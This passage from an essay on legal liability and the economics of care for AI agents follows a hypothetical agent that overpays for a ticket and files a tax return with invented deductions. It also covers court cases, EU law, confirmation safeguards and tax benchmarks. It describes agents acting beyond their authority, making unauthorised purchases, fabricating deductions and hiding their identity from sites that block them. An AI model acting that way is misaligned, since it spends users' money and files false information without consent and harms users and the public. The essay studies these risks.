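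Not all courts have been as receptive. In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a New York appeals court dismissed claims that social media companies had addicted a mass murderer through the design of their services. It held that, even if the services were products, a federal law barred the claims because it protects websites from liability for other people's posts. That defence fits an AI agent less well, because no third party wrote Maya's deductions.

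The developer could still rely on the distinction in *Garcia* by arguing that an invented deduction is content. Maya would answer that her complaint is about a missing safeguard, since the program could submit a return without matching each deduction to a document. In most states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A warning in the terms that the agent makes mistakes would not necessarily defeat the claim, because under the 1998 restatement a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available.

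### Why a financial loss is usually not enough

Even if Maya proves all this, her claim will probably fail because of the economic loss rule. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but it does not normally cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from such injury or damage. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claims because a product's failure to perform as promised is a matter for contract law.

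The ticket and the penalty are both pure economic losses, so the rule limits Maya to a claim under the contract, which is capped at $100. If her agent had ordered the wrong medicine and she had become ill, she could have claimed her medical bills and lost wages.

One justification for the rule is that the parties to a sale can decide in advance who bears the risk that the product will disappoint, and set the price accordingly. The turbine buyers could do this, but Maya could not negotiate and had no way to estimate how often the agent invents deductions. Another justification is that financial losses can spread without limit. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, partly because it saw no clear way to limit who could recover. Maya's claim does not raise that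 problem, since the developer knows who its customers are and each loss falls on one of them.

### Negligence and misrepresentation

The rule also blocks many negligence claims, with exceptions for some professionals. A client can sue an accountant for carelessness even if the only loss is a tax penalty. Maya would argue that she should likewise be able to sue a developer that sells completed returns, especially if tax law already treats it as the preparer of her return.

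Courts have been reluctant to apply professional negligence to software companies. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a new tort of "computer malpractice", and many courts have followed it. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), by contrast, the court held an accounting firm to a professional standard when it helped a client choose a computer system, but there the firm's own staff had given the advice. Nobody at the developer advised Maya, so a court could decide that her $40 paid for a tool rather than professional advice.

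If a court did accept the claim, the developer would blame her for not reading the return. In most states, her damages would fall in proportion to her share of the fault, which the jury might well find large because the invented deductions were easy to spot.

A claim for negligent misrepresentation avoids the economic loss rule in many states. A business is liable if it carelessly gives someone false information to guide a transaction and that person loses money by reasonably relying on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal allowed such a claim after the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

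Moffatt relied on a specific statement, and Maya may not have one, since her agent bought the ticket and filed the return without making any. If it had told her afterwards that the seat was refundable, and she had therefore let the 24 hours for free cancellation pass, she would have lost the chance to get her money back because of a false report. She could also rely on a message that every deduction matched her documents. The developer would respond that she agreed in its terms not to rely on the agent without checking.

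A fraud claim is harder to prove but avoids both the economic loss rule and the cap. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the duty to disclose arises independently of the contract and the harm goes beyond the risks the parties contemplated. Maya would need evidence that the developer knew its agent invented deductions and hid this from customers.

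### Consumer protection statutes

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most let consumers sue. These statutes often cover purely financial losses and require no proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. In Massachusetts, a consumer can recover double or triple damages for a wilful or knowing violation, as well as her lawyer's fees, which makes a claim of $1,660 easier to bring.

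The developer's advertising is the most promising basis for a claim. If the developer promised "accurate returns, guaranteed" while its own tests showed the agent inventing deductions, Maya could argue that the advertisement deceived her. A disclaimer deep in the terms does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. Her case would be much weaker if the developer had advertised honestly and the agent had made a mistake.

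Regulators can also act against the developer, and an arbitration clause between Maya and the developer does not bind them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalized in 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers. But the FTC cannot always obtain refunds for consumers, and it is unlikely to act over one wrong ticket.

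### The European Product Liability Directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so the maker of the agent's underlying model could be liable as well as the agent's developer.

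The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements or caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption. Its terms cannot exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect.

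None of this would help Maya if she lived in Europe, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work do not count. According to the preamble, pure economic loss alone does not create liability. If her agent deleted her family photographs while looking for receipts, she could claim the cost of recovering them, but she could not claim for a tax penalty or an overpriced ticket.

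A second law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her more. It would have supported claims under each country's own fault rules, some of which cover purely financial losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

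If Maya lived in Europe, she would do better under contract law. A 2019 EU directive requires digital content and services to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, and the supplier cannot exclude this duty. She could get a price reduction or end the contract, but national law determines whether she can also recover the penalty. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care. The trader cannot limit its liability for breaking that duty to less than the price paid, and a higher cap must still be fair.

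### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Maya's developer could not defend a claim in California by saying that the model chose the deductions by itself.

The law creates no new claim, however. Maya would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and the developer could still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame her for not checking. The economic loss rule still applies. The law covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it, so if someone sued Maya over what her agent had done, she could not use its autonomy as a defense either.

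The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would change more. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict developers' use of contract terms to limit their liability. Most importantly for Maya, its definition of harm includes financial injury, so she could bring a product claim without having been physically injured.

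Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its broad definition of harm would meet the main objection to a claim like Maya's, but could also make developers liable for every poor bargain an agent makes. Courts would have to decide when a bad purchase shows a defect rather than an ordinary disappointment.

### Claims by the website the agent used

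Website operators can also have claims against the developer or the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

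Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

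The judges held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers. They described its assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On the evidence before them, it was the user who accessed the store, through her own computer. This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the same court held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

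This reasoning matches the e-commerce statutes, which also treat the program as the user's tool. The ruling does not protect developers generally, because the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. A developer could not cite it as a defense to Maya's claim over her tax return.

Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, points out that courts may now look more closely at how a developer helps its users. Ticket brokers used software from a company called RMG to buy scarce seats, and Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against the company. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG routed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. A developer's involvement could at some point make it the one accessing the site, but the Ninth Circuit did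 not define that point.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

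That weekend, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said that the agent cannot see users' passwords or payment details.

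If the user is the one who accesses the store, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with customers. A store would struggle to prove that one customer's agent had cost it money, so it is more likely to cancel her order or close her account than to sue her. It has more reason to sue the developer, perhaps for inducing thousands of customers to break their contracts. The economic loss rule would not normally stop that claim, because inducing a breach of contract is an intentional wrong. If the developer's terms include an indemnity like Anthropic's, the developer could then try to recover part of the cost from its users.

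## When liability makes restraint worth building

Unlike a human assistant, Maya's agent has nothing to lose by buying a $640 ticket, so it will ask her first only if its developer makes it. The developer could build in restraints, which are features that make an agent check, ask, limit itself or refuse before it acts. Restraints cost money, and a developer whose terms cap each customer's claim at $100 may save little in liability by adding them.

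### The economics of taking care

Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly with car crashes, pollution and dangerous products in mind. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in a 1970 book that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so society should accept an accident if preventing it would cost more than the harm. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers the book the most important on tort theory in fifty years.

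In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed a test for who should pay for an accident. The court should ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't need to work out which precautions were worthwhile. For an invented deduction, the best-placed party is usually the developer.

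In the standard model, which comes from the economist Steven Shavell and appears in his *Liability for Accidents* (2005), an injurer spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays h after every accident, so it bears the whole sum and chooses the best level. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the injurer meets it, because that costs less than taking less care and paying for accidents.

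The two rules can therefore produce the same care, but negligence also requires the court to know what precautions were possible and what they cost. An injurer that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. A developer that met it would leave the cost of its remaining errors out of the price of its tax service, and would sell too much of the service. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises negligence law on this ground.

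### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs a developer c per return and lowers the error rate by d. If each error causes a loss L, the check prevents an average loss of d × L per return, so it is worthwhile for society whenever c is less than d × L. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in the 1940s, under which a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

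The developer's own calculation is different, because it does not pay for all of every loss. Let s be the share of the loss it bears and q the chance that someone detects the error. The check saves the developer money only if

c < s × d × q × L

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the term "disappearing defendant" for the problem that q represents, in which nobody brings the injurer to court.

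Hand doubted that anyone could put reliable numbers on his test, and the numbers here are only illustrative. In this example, the check costs $4 a return and cuts the proportion of false returns from 2% to 0.5%. Each false return, like Maya's, omits $6,000 of tax and exposes the customer to a $1,200 penalty. If the IRS caught them all, the check would save 1.5% of $1,200, or $18 a return. The developer would gain from building the check if the developer bore more than 22% of the loss. Under a $100 cap, the developer bears about 8% and would save only $1.50 a return, so it would leave out the $4 check.

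If the IRS catches only one false return in ten, the $18 falls to $1.80, and the developer would not build the check even if it had to reimburse every customer's penalty in full. A $1,000 preparer penalty adds another $1.50, but the total of $3.30 is still 70 cents too little to make the check worth building.

Yet the same check protects an average of $90 in tax per return, $81 of which the IRS would otherwise never collect. Maya owes her tax by law, and if she doesn't pay it, other taxpayers have to make up the difference or go without what it would have paid for. An economist might still distinguish unpaid tax from a loss like a wrecked car, since Maya keeps the money the Treasury doesn't get.

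### What the IRS is likely to catch

The real chance of detection depends mainly on whether someone else has reported the item to the IRS. Employers report wages on Form W-2, and banks and other payers report interest and other income on versions of Form 1099. The IRS's computers compare these forms with tax returns. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, this matching programme closed 987,460 cases in fiscal year 2025 and added $5.9 billion in tax and other charges, or about $6,000 a case. The agency also checks returns for arithmetic errors before it pays refunds, and uses the forms to find people who have not filed.

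The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, reports that the IRS handled almost 163 million individual returns that year, so the matching cases were about 0.6% of the total. That percentage doesn't measure the chance of catching a false return, because most returns have no mismatch to find. If an agent misread Maya's wages, the IRS would probably notice. But charities do not normally report cash gifts to the IRS, so it would have no record to check against an invented $14,000 donation.

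Only an audit is likely to expose that donation. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in 2025. Even if all of them had been audits of individuals, they would have covered about 0.3% of individual returns, the same rate that Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* gives for 2018 returns. The rate was 6.6% for people who reported income of at least $10 million for 2021, but Maya earns far less.

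Audits are also becoming rarer. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individual returns dropped by 30% in a year, and that the Treasury's inspector general attributed the fall in audit revenue largely to staff cuts. Total enforcement revenue fell by only about 5%, to $93.8 billion (Taxgirl, 2026), but much of this revenue comes from collecting tax debts, which uncovers few new errors.

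At a detection rate of 0.3%, the $4 check would reduce the developer's expected penalties by about 10 cents a return, even if the developer bore both the customer's penalty and its own. The IRS does not choose returns entirely at random, so a return with $26,000 of unsupported deductions may attract more attention than average, but the detection rate would have to be above 12% for the developer to break even on the check.

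A developer that responds only to liability will therefore check wages and interest carefully but not donations. The IRS would probably have corrected errors in wages and interest anyway, so the developer is building restraint where the public needs it least.

### Why customers want restraint from a shopping agent

Customers can give a developer a reason to build restraints even if the law does not. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes harm to a seller's own customers from harm to strangers. Customers who know the risks consider the full price, which is what they pay plus the losses they expect to bear.

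Suppose a shopping agent overspends by $460 on 2% of bookings, and a rival's confirmation step cuts that rate to 0.5%. The first agent charges $1 a booking, but its mistakes cost users another $9.20 on average, for a full price of $10.20. The rival charges $3 and its mistakes cost $2.30, for a full price of $5.30. Informed customers would choose the rival even without court intervention.

Consumers have to know which agent is safer, though. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners know how risky restaurants are in general but cannot tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant therefore cannot charge more for being cleaner, and none has a reason to try. Maya may likewise know that shopping agents overspend but not how hers compares with others. Liability would help, and so would published error rates for each agent.

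A false tax return benefits the customer at the public's expense. If the IRS detects 10% of false returns, one like Maya's leaves the customer $6,000 better off nine times in ten. The tenth time, she repays the tax and loses $1,200, ignoring interest. On average she gains $5,280, so a check that prevents 1.5% of such returns would cost her about $79 a return. A customer who cared only about money would pay to have the check removed unless the IRS caught more than 83% of false returns.

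Most users are probably more honest than that, and many would pay something to avoid a letter from the IRS. But even an honest user may prefer the agent that finds her the larger refund, so competition among tax agents can reward the developer that checks less.

### Whether reputation is enough

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability adds much to the pressure companies already face to make widely sold products safe, since accidents drive away customers and attract regulators. Studies of several such products had found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability. Every dollar that reaches a victim also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

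In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that this is weak evidence for abolishing a whole branch of law. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell leave out accountability, the principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer responsible. Coleman similarly objects that Calabresi treats accidents as costs when many are also wrongs.

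For purchases, Polinsky and Shavell have a good case. Users see the charge on their card statements and complain publicly, and few would pay a lawyer to recover $460. But if nobody sues, the threat of a lawsuit prevents nothing. Shavell's survey gives an example in which a harm of $100 is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the risk to 1%. A lawsuit costs the victim $200, so no victim sues and the injurer doesn't spend the $1. If victims could be relied on to sue, the average total cost would be $4 instead of $100. A cheap way to claim, such as a card issuer's refund scheme, can create the same threat without the legal bill.

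Polinsky and Shavell's argument is much weaker for false tax returns. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, who cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere, and a false return harms the public, which is a stranger to Maya's developer. The developer would lose customers if thousands of them received penalty notices, but few would at current audit rates, and the notices might arrive a year or two after the returns.

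### Whether users should check for themselves

Excusing the developer because Maya could have found the invented deductions by reading her return can make prevention needlessly expensive. Calabresi and Hirschoff give an example in which the injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the victim's carelessness is a complete defence, the injurer can save its $5 and rely on the victim to spend $50. Nobody is hurt, but prevention costs $45 more than necessary.

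If Maya takes half an hour to read the return and values her time at $30 an hour, her review costs $15, compared with $4 for the developer's check. She may also be worse at spotting errors. A former head of the IRS warns in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* that even professional preparers may accept an AI system's confident answer without verifying it. As the number of returns grows, their reviews may become less thorough even though the written procedure stays the same. A consumer who files once a year, and bought an agent to avoid the paperwork, is unlikely to be more careful.

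Maya knows some things that the developer does not, such as whether she gave $14,000 to charity. It would probably take the least effort for the program to flag each deduction that has no document and ask Maya about it. Shavell's model supports dividing responsibility this way, because a negligence rule can give both sides a reason to take care if the court sets a sensible standard for each.

A developer might instead add a final button that says "I have reviewed this return". Many users will press it without reading the return, so it hardly lowers the error rate, but it may persuade a court to blame the user. Suppose every false return comes to light and the developer bears half of each customer's $1,200 penalty. The $4 check would save the developer an average of $9 per return, a net gain of $5. If a button costing 5 cents reduced the developer's share from half to a tenth, it would save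 $9.60 per return even if it prevented no errors, a net gain of $9.55.

The developer would choose the confirmation button unless courts looked at whether it worked. A court or regulator should therefore ask how many errors a confirmation step prevents in practice, and give the developer no credit if it prevents none.

### Whether liability would keep useful agents off the market

Strict liability can raise the price of an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. If the IRS found every error, a developer that had built the check would still owe $2,200 on 0.5% of returns, counting its own penalty and the customer's. That averages $11 a return, which together with the $4 cost of the check would raise the price from $40 to $55. Some customers would go back to doing their own returns, which would probably not make the tax system more accurate, since the Government Accountability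 Office estimated that half of self-prepared returns contained errors.

Legal uncertainty adds to the problem. Shavell finds that when courts may misjudge how much care a company took, the company tends to take too much to be safe. For example, an agent that asked its user about every $12 receipt would protect its developer but save the user little time.

At a detection rate of 10%, though, the remaining liability is only $1.10 a return, which would hardly keep anyone out of the market. The objection is stronger for purchases, because users notice most of the errors. Even with the confirmation step, a developer that refunded every $460 overspend would pay an average of $2.30 a booking, which may be more than it earns on each one.

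### Developers that cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 that treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, and so takes too little care. Software makes this problem worse because a single fault can produce thousands of claims at once.

Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets files a million returns. Without the check, 20,000 of them are false. If the errors form a pattern and the IRS traces them all, the developer owes $44 million without the check and $11 million with it. Either sum would bankrupt it, so spending $4 million on the check gains its owners nothing.

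If the check is a complete defence, however, the developer spends $4 million, owes nothing and keeps the other $6 million. This is why Shavell finds the problem less serious under negligence than under strict liability. An injurer that takes proper care escapes the whole claim, instead of only making a claim less likely.

Another answer is to make a richer company liable as well, if it has some control over the one that causes the harm. A model maker could refuse to supply a tax developer that did not test its agent. It would also have to investigate its customers, and might turn away the small ones.

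### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how much the $4 check would save the developer per return under different rules, using the same illustrative figures. The developer builds the check only where it saves more than $4.

| Rule | Every error found | 10% found | 0.3% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's claim capped at $100 | $1.50 | $0.15 | less than 1 cent |
| $1,000 preparer penalty only | $15.00 | $1.50 | 5 cents |
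| Strict liability for the customer's $1,200 only | $18.00 | $1.80 | 5 cents |
| Strict liability and preparer penalty | $33.00 | $3.30 | 10 cents |
| The same, but no liability if the check is in place | $44.00 | $4.40 | 13 cents |

Developers cannot escape preparer penalties through their terms of service, and no customer has to sue. But the penalties are too small for errors that usually stay hidden. Shavell's remedy for hidden harm is to divide the payment by the chance of detection, so that an injurer caught one time in ten pays ten times the harm. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty alone would justify the $4 check only if it exceeded $2,667. The existing $5,000 penalty for reckless or wilful conduct is large enough, if the IRS can prove such conduct. At a detection rate of 0.3%, the penalty would have to be almost $89,000 for a $40 return, and a few dozen such penalties would bankrupt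 a small company.

Strict liability suits purchases better. The user notices the error, her instructions and the receipt show its size, and nobody has to investigate how the developer tested its model. The confirmation step in the earlier example would save a fully liable developer $6.90 a booking. For tax returns, strict liability towards the customer leaves a gap, because she has no claim until the IRS finds the error.

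A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken specified steps. The last row of the table shows its effect. At 10% detection, it is the only rule in the table that leads the developer to build the check. However, the customer bears the remaining penalties, and the developer has no reason to do better than the rule requires. Regulators would also have to update the standard as agents improved. They should define it by an error rate that the agent achieves in independent tests, because a rule that only required a confirmation step would protect developers who added the useless button.

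Compulsory insurance covers losses that developers cannot pay for themselves. Few of these developers would buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they could never have paid. In an example from Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that share is seven-tenths. The paper concludes that a duty to insure tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it when they cannot. Such requirements can also shut out useful companies with few assets.

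Insurers may be able to judge a software agent's care better than a driver's, since they can run the agent on sample returns and count the mistakes. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. But a premium reflects only the claims an insurer expects to pay. If the IRS finds one false return in ten, adding the check would lower the premium for covering customers' penalties by about $1.80, so the developer still would not add it.

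None of these remedies works for an invented donation at today's audit rates, because all of them depend on someone finding the error. For harms that victims cannot see, such as an odourless pollutant, Shavell's survey suggests that the state can regulate the activity directly or charge a fee equal to the expected harm. The IRS already decides who may file returns electronically and tests their software. It could give each tax agent sample returns with known answers, including some with missing receipts, and refuse filings from any agent that invented too many deductions.

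Alternatively, Congress could charge developers a fee per return that rose with the error rate in those tests. A fee equal to the tax lost to undetected errors would be $108 a return at an error rate of 2% and $27 at 0.5%, assuming the IRS detects 10% of errors. Even $27 is a lot to add to a $40 service, but a much smaller fee would be enough, as long as the check lowered the fee by more than $4.

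## What restraints developers have built and how well they work

The largest developers have built agents that are supposed to stop before they spend money. If Maya had used one of these to find her ticket, it should have asked her before paying $640 or left the purchase to her. She would have less protection against a false tax return, and no developer pays a fee for false returns its agent produces.

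### Stopping before a purchase

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now offers a cloud browser, in which an agent works on a remote computer and continues after the user closes their own browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation before any step that is hard to reverse or creates a financial or legal commitment, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, so a user who lets the agent open any airline's site should still be asked before it pays. Sometimes the user has to take over and finish the transaction. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that when the reviewer was asked to take over in August 2026, the screen was frozen.

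Anthropic is stricter about purchases and more relaxed about most other steps. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent. In the first, the user approves each action or an initial plan. In the second, which is the default in the newer version of the side panel, the agent keeps going while an automatic check looks for unsafe actions. The third has no checks. But Anthropic prohibits the agent from making purchases, trading investments or creating accounts in every mode, so Maya would have had to buy the ticket herself.

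Google designed its agentic checkout to buy only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. A spending limit like this would have stopped a $640 purchase, but it would have let through a non-refundable ticket at $180, because it checks the price and not the terms. If the wrong item arrives, Google tells the user to contact the shop. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini leaves the final step of a task, such as placing an order, to the user.

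Some of these restraints are more reliable than others. Google's agent in the Chrome browser always asks before it opens certain banking and medical sites, because ordinary code checks the address against a fixed list. Before a purchase, however, 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that the agent "will try to pause". That pause appears to depend on the model recognising that the next click will spend money. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and Google tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does.

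Newer models seem to break such limits less often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. In an internal OpenAI test of agents operating a computer, reported by the software site Tenten, the rate of unintended behaviour was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. Adding an automatic reviewer lowered the rates to 4.3% and 1.8%. The reviewer reduced Sol's rate almost as much as switching to Astra did, which suggests that developers can make a cheaper model much safer by adding one.

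The 57% success rate in Visa's trial is still the best available figure for how often an agent buys the wrong thing on an ordinary shopping trip, which OpenAI's test does not measure. A confirmation step can catch some of the 43% of attempts that failed, but only where the mistake is visible on the user's screen.

### Tax agents that draft but do not file

Perplexity launched Computer for Taxes on 2 April 2026 for subscribers paying $17 a month. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (2026), the agent reads the user's documents, asks about her finances and fills in the official federal forms. The tax rules are in separate modules, so Perplexity can update them when the law changes without retraining the model.

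Perplexity's agent does not file the return, and Perplexity describes the result as for reference only, not legal tax advice. If Maya had used the agent, she would have had to send the return to the IRS herself, which would have given her a chance to notice $26,000 of deductions she had never heard of. Perplexity could still count as her tax return preparer.

In its trial, PYMNTS refused to give the agent a Social Security number, and the agent finished the tax return without it. This does little harm because anyone can see on the form that the number is missing. It would be a serious fault if the agent asked for a donation receipt, did not get one and claimed the deduction anyway.

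Perplexity also promotes the product as a way to find money that a professional has missed. It says the agent found that one return prepared by an attorney understated deductions for overtime pay by 67%. Finding real deductions is a proper service, but it is also where an agent that claims too much looks most helpful. But some early users complained that the agent missed state deductions, and several went back to traditional software.

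### Intuit's calculation engine

Intuit has partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but TurboTax calculates tax with a tax engine, a conventional program that always gives the same answer for the same figures, and not with a language model. Keela Robison, who runs Intuit's AI work on TurboTax, told the personal finance site Money (2026) that the company had tested leading models before the filing season. She said the models confused tax years and deadlines and misunderstood new tax benefits, and that even those trained on the relevant law made calculation mistakes.

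A newer company, april, also uses a fixed program, but builds it with an AI tool that turns tax law into software. Its founder estimates that this is about 20 times as fast as people working alone. The founder's reasons for using a fixed program were that a language model may not give the same answer twice and that nobody can audit how it reached one. Developers without their own tax engine can use another company's. Anthropic's *Aiwyn Tax (formerly Column Tax)* describes a connection through which Claude sends a user's figures to such an engine and gets back a completed Form 1040.

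An engine like this can apply the limits on charitable deductions correctly, but it would not have protected Maya, because it would have accepted a $14,000 donation that the language model had invented. The developer would still need to add a check on each deduction before the figures reached the engine.

### How accurate AI is on tax returns

Column Tax, the company whose tax engine Claude can now use, turned 51 of its test cases into *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the main public test of tax calculation. Each model received all the taxpayer's information and had to produce the main lines of a 2024 return. A return counted as correct only if every checked line was right. The best model in July 2025 got fewer than a third of the returns right. Column Tax had a commercial interest in showing that models need an engine, but later researchers with no such product have found similar weaknesses.

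In *Law And Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues tested newer models on tax returns for 2025. The table shows the share of returns that each model got entirely right. For the last column, the model turned the IRS's forms and instructions into a program, corrected the program using a different set of sample returns, and ran it on the test cases instead of calculating the returns itself.

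| Model | Calculating directly | With web search | Writing and correcting a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

Many of the failures were near misses. With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6% of individual entries right, and its score for whole returns rose to 78% when small differences did not count. The researchers' own method, which finds the faulty entry and has the model rewrite only that part, also reached 100% with GPT-6, but with the two Claude models it did worse than ordinary debugging.

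These results support Intuit's decision to keep a fixed engine, but weaken the argument that only people can build one. GPT-6 is unreliable when it calculates a tax return line by line, but it made no errors on this test when it wrote software to do the calculation, which others can inspect and rerun. A small developer could therefore have a checked engine without taking years to write it.

TaxCalcBench gives the model every fact it needs, which Maya did not do. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is closer to her situation. Its 55 invented taxpayers cover 63 tax issues, and an accountant reviewed every case. The agent receives only some of the facts and can get the rest by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. An agent that guesses instead of asking will usually get the return wrong.

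Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right, in 64.0% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final outcome, in 81.8%. Errors clustered in a few areas, such as the medical and dental deduction, where Opus 5.5's error rate was more than five times its average. A developer could use results like this to decide where its agent must ask for documents, without making it question the user about every line.

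Consumers may have received much worse answers. PYMNTS also describes a test by the tax software company TaxSlayer in which four chatbots misstated the refund or tax due by more than $2,000 on average. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) cites a university study in which chatbots answered a simple question about tax on selling a home incorrectly about two-thirds of the time. Both tests predate the models in the table.

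None of these tests measures how often an agent invents a deduction. They count an overstated deduction and an overlooked one equally, although overstating a deduction costs the public money and overlooking one costs the user. A regulator that wanted to charge developers for false returns would have to count the two errors separately.

### What people ask machines to do

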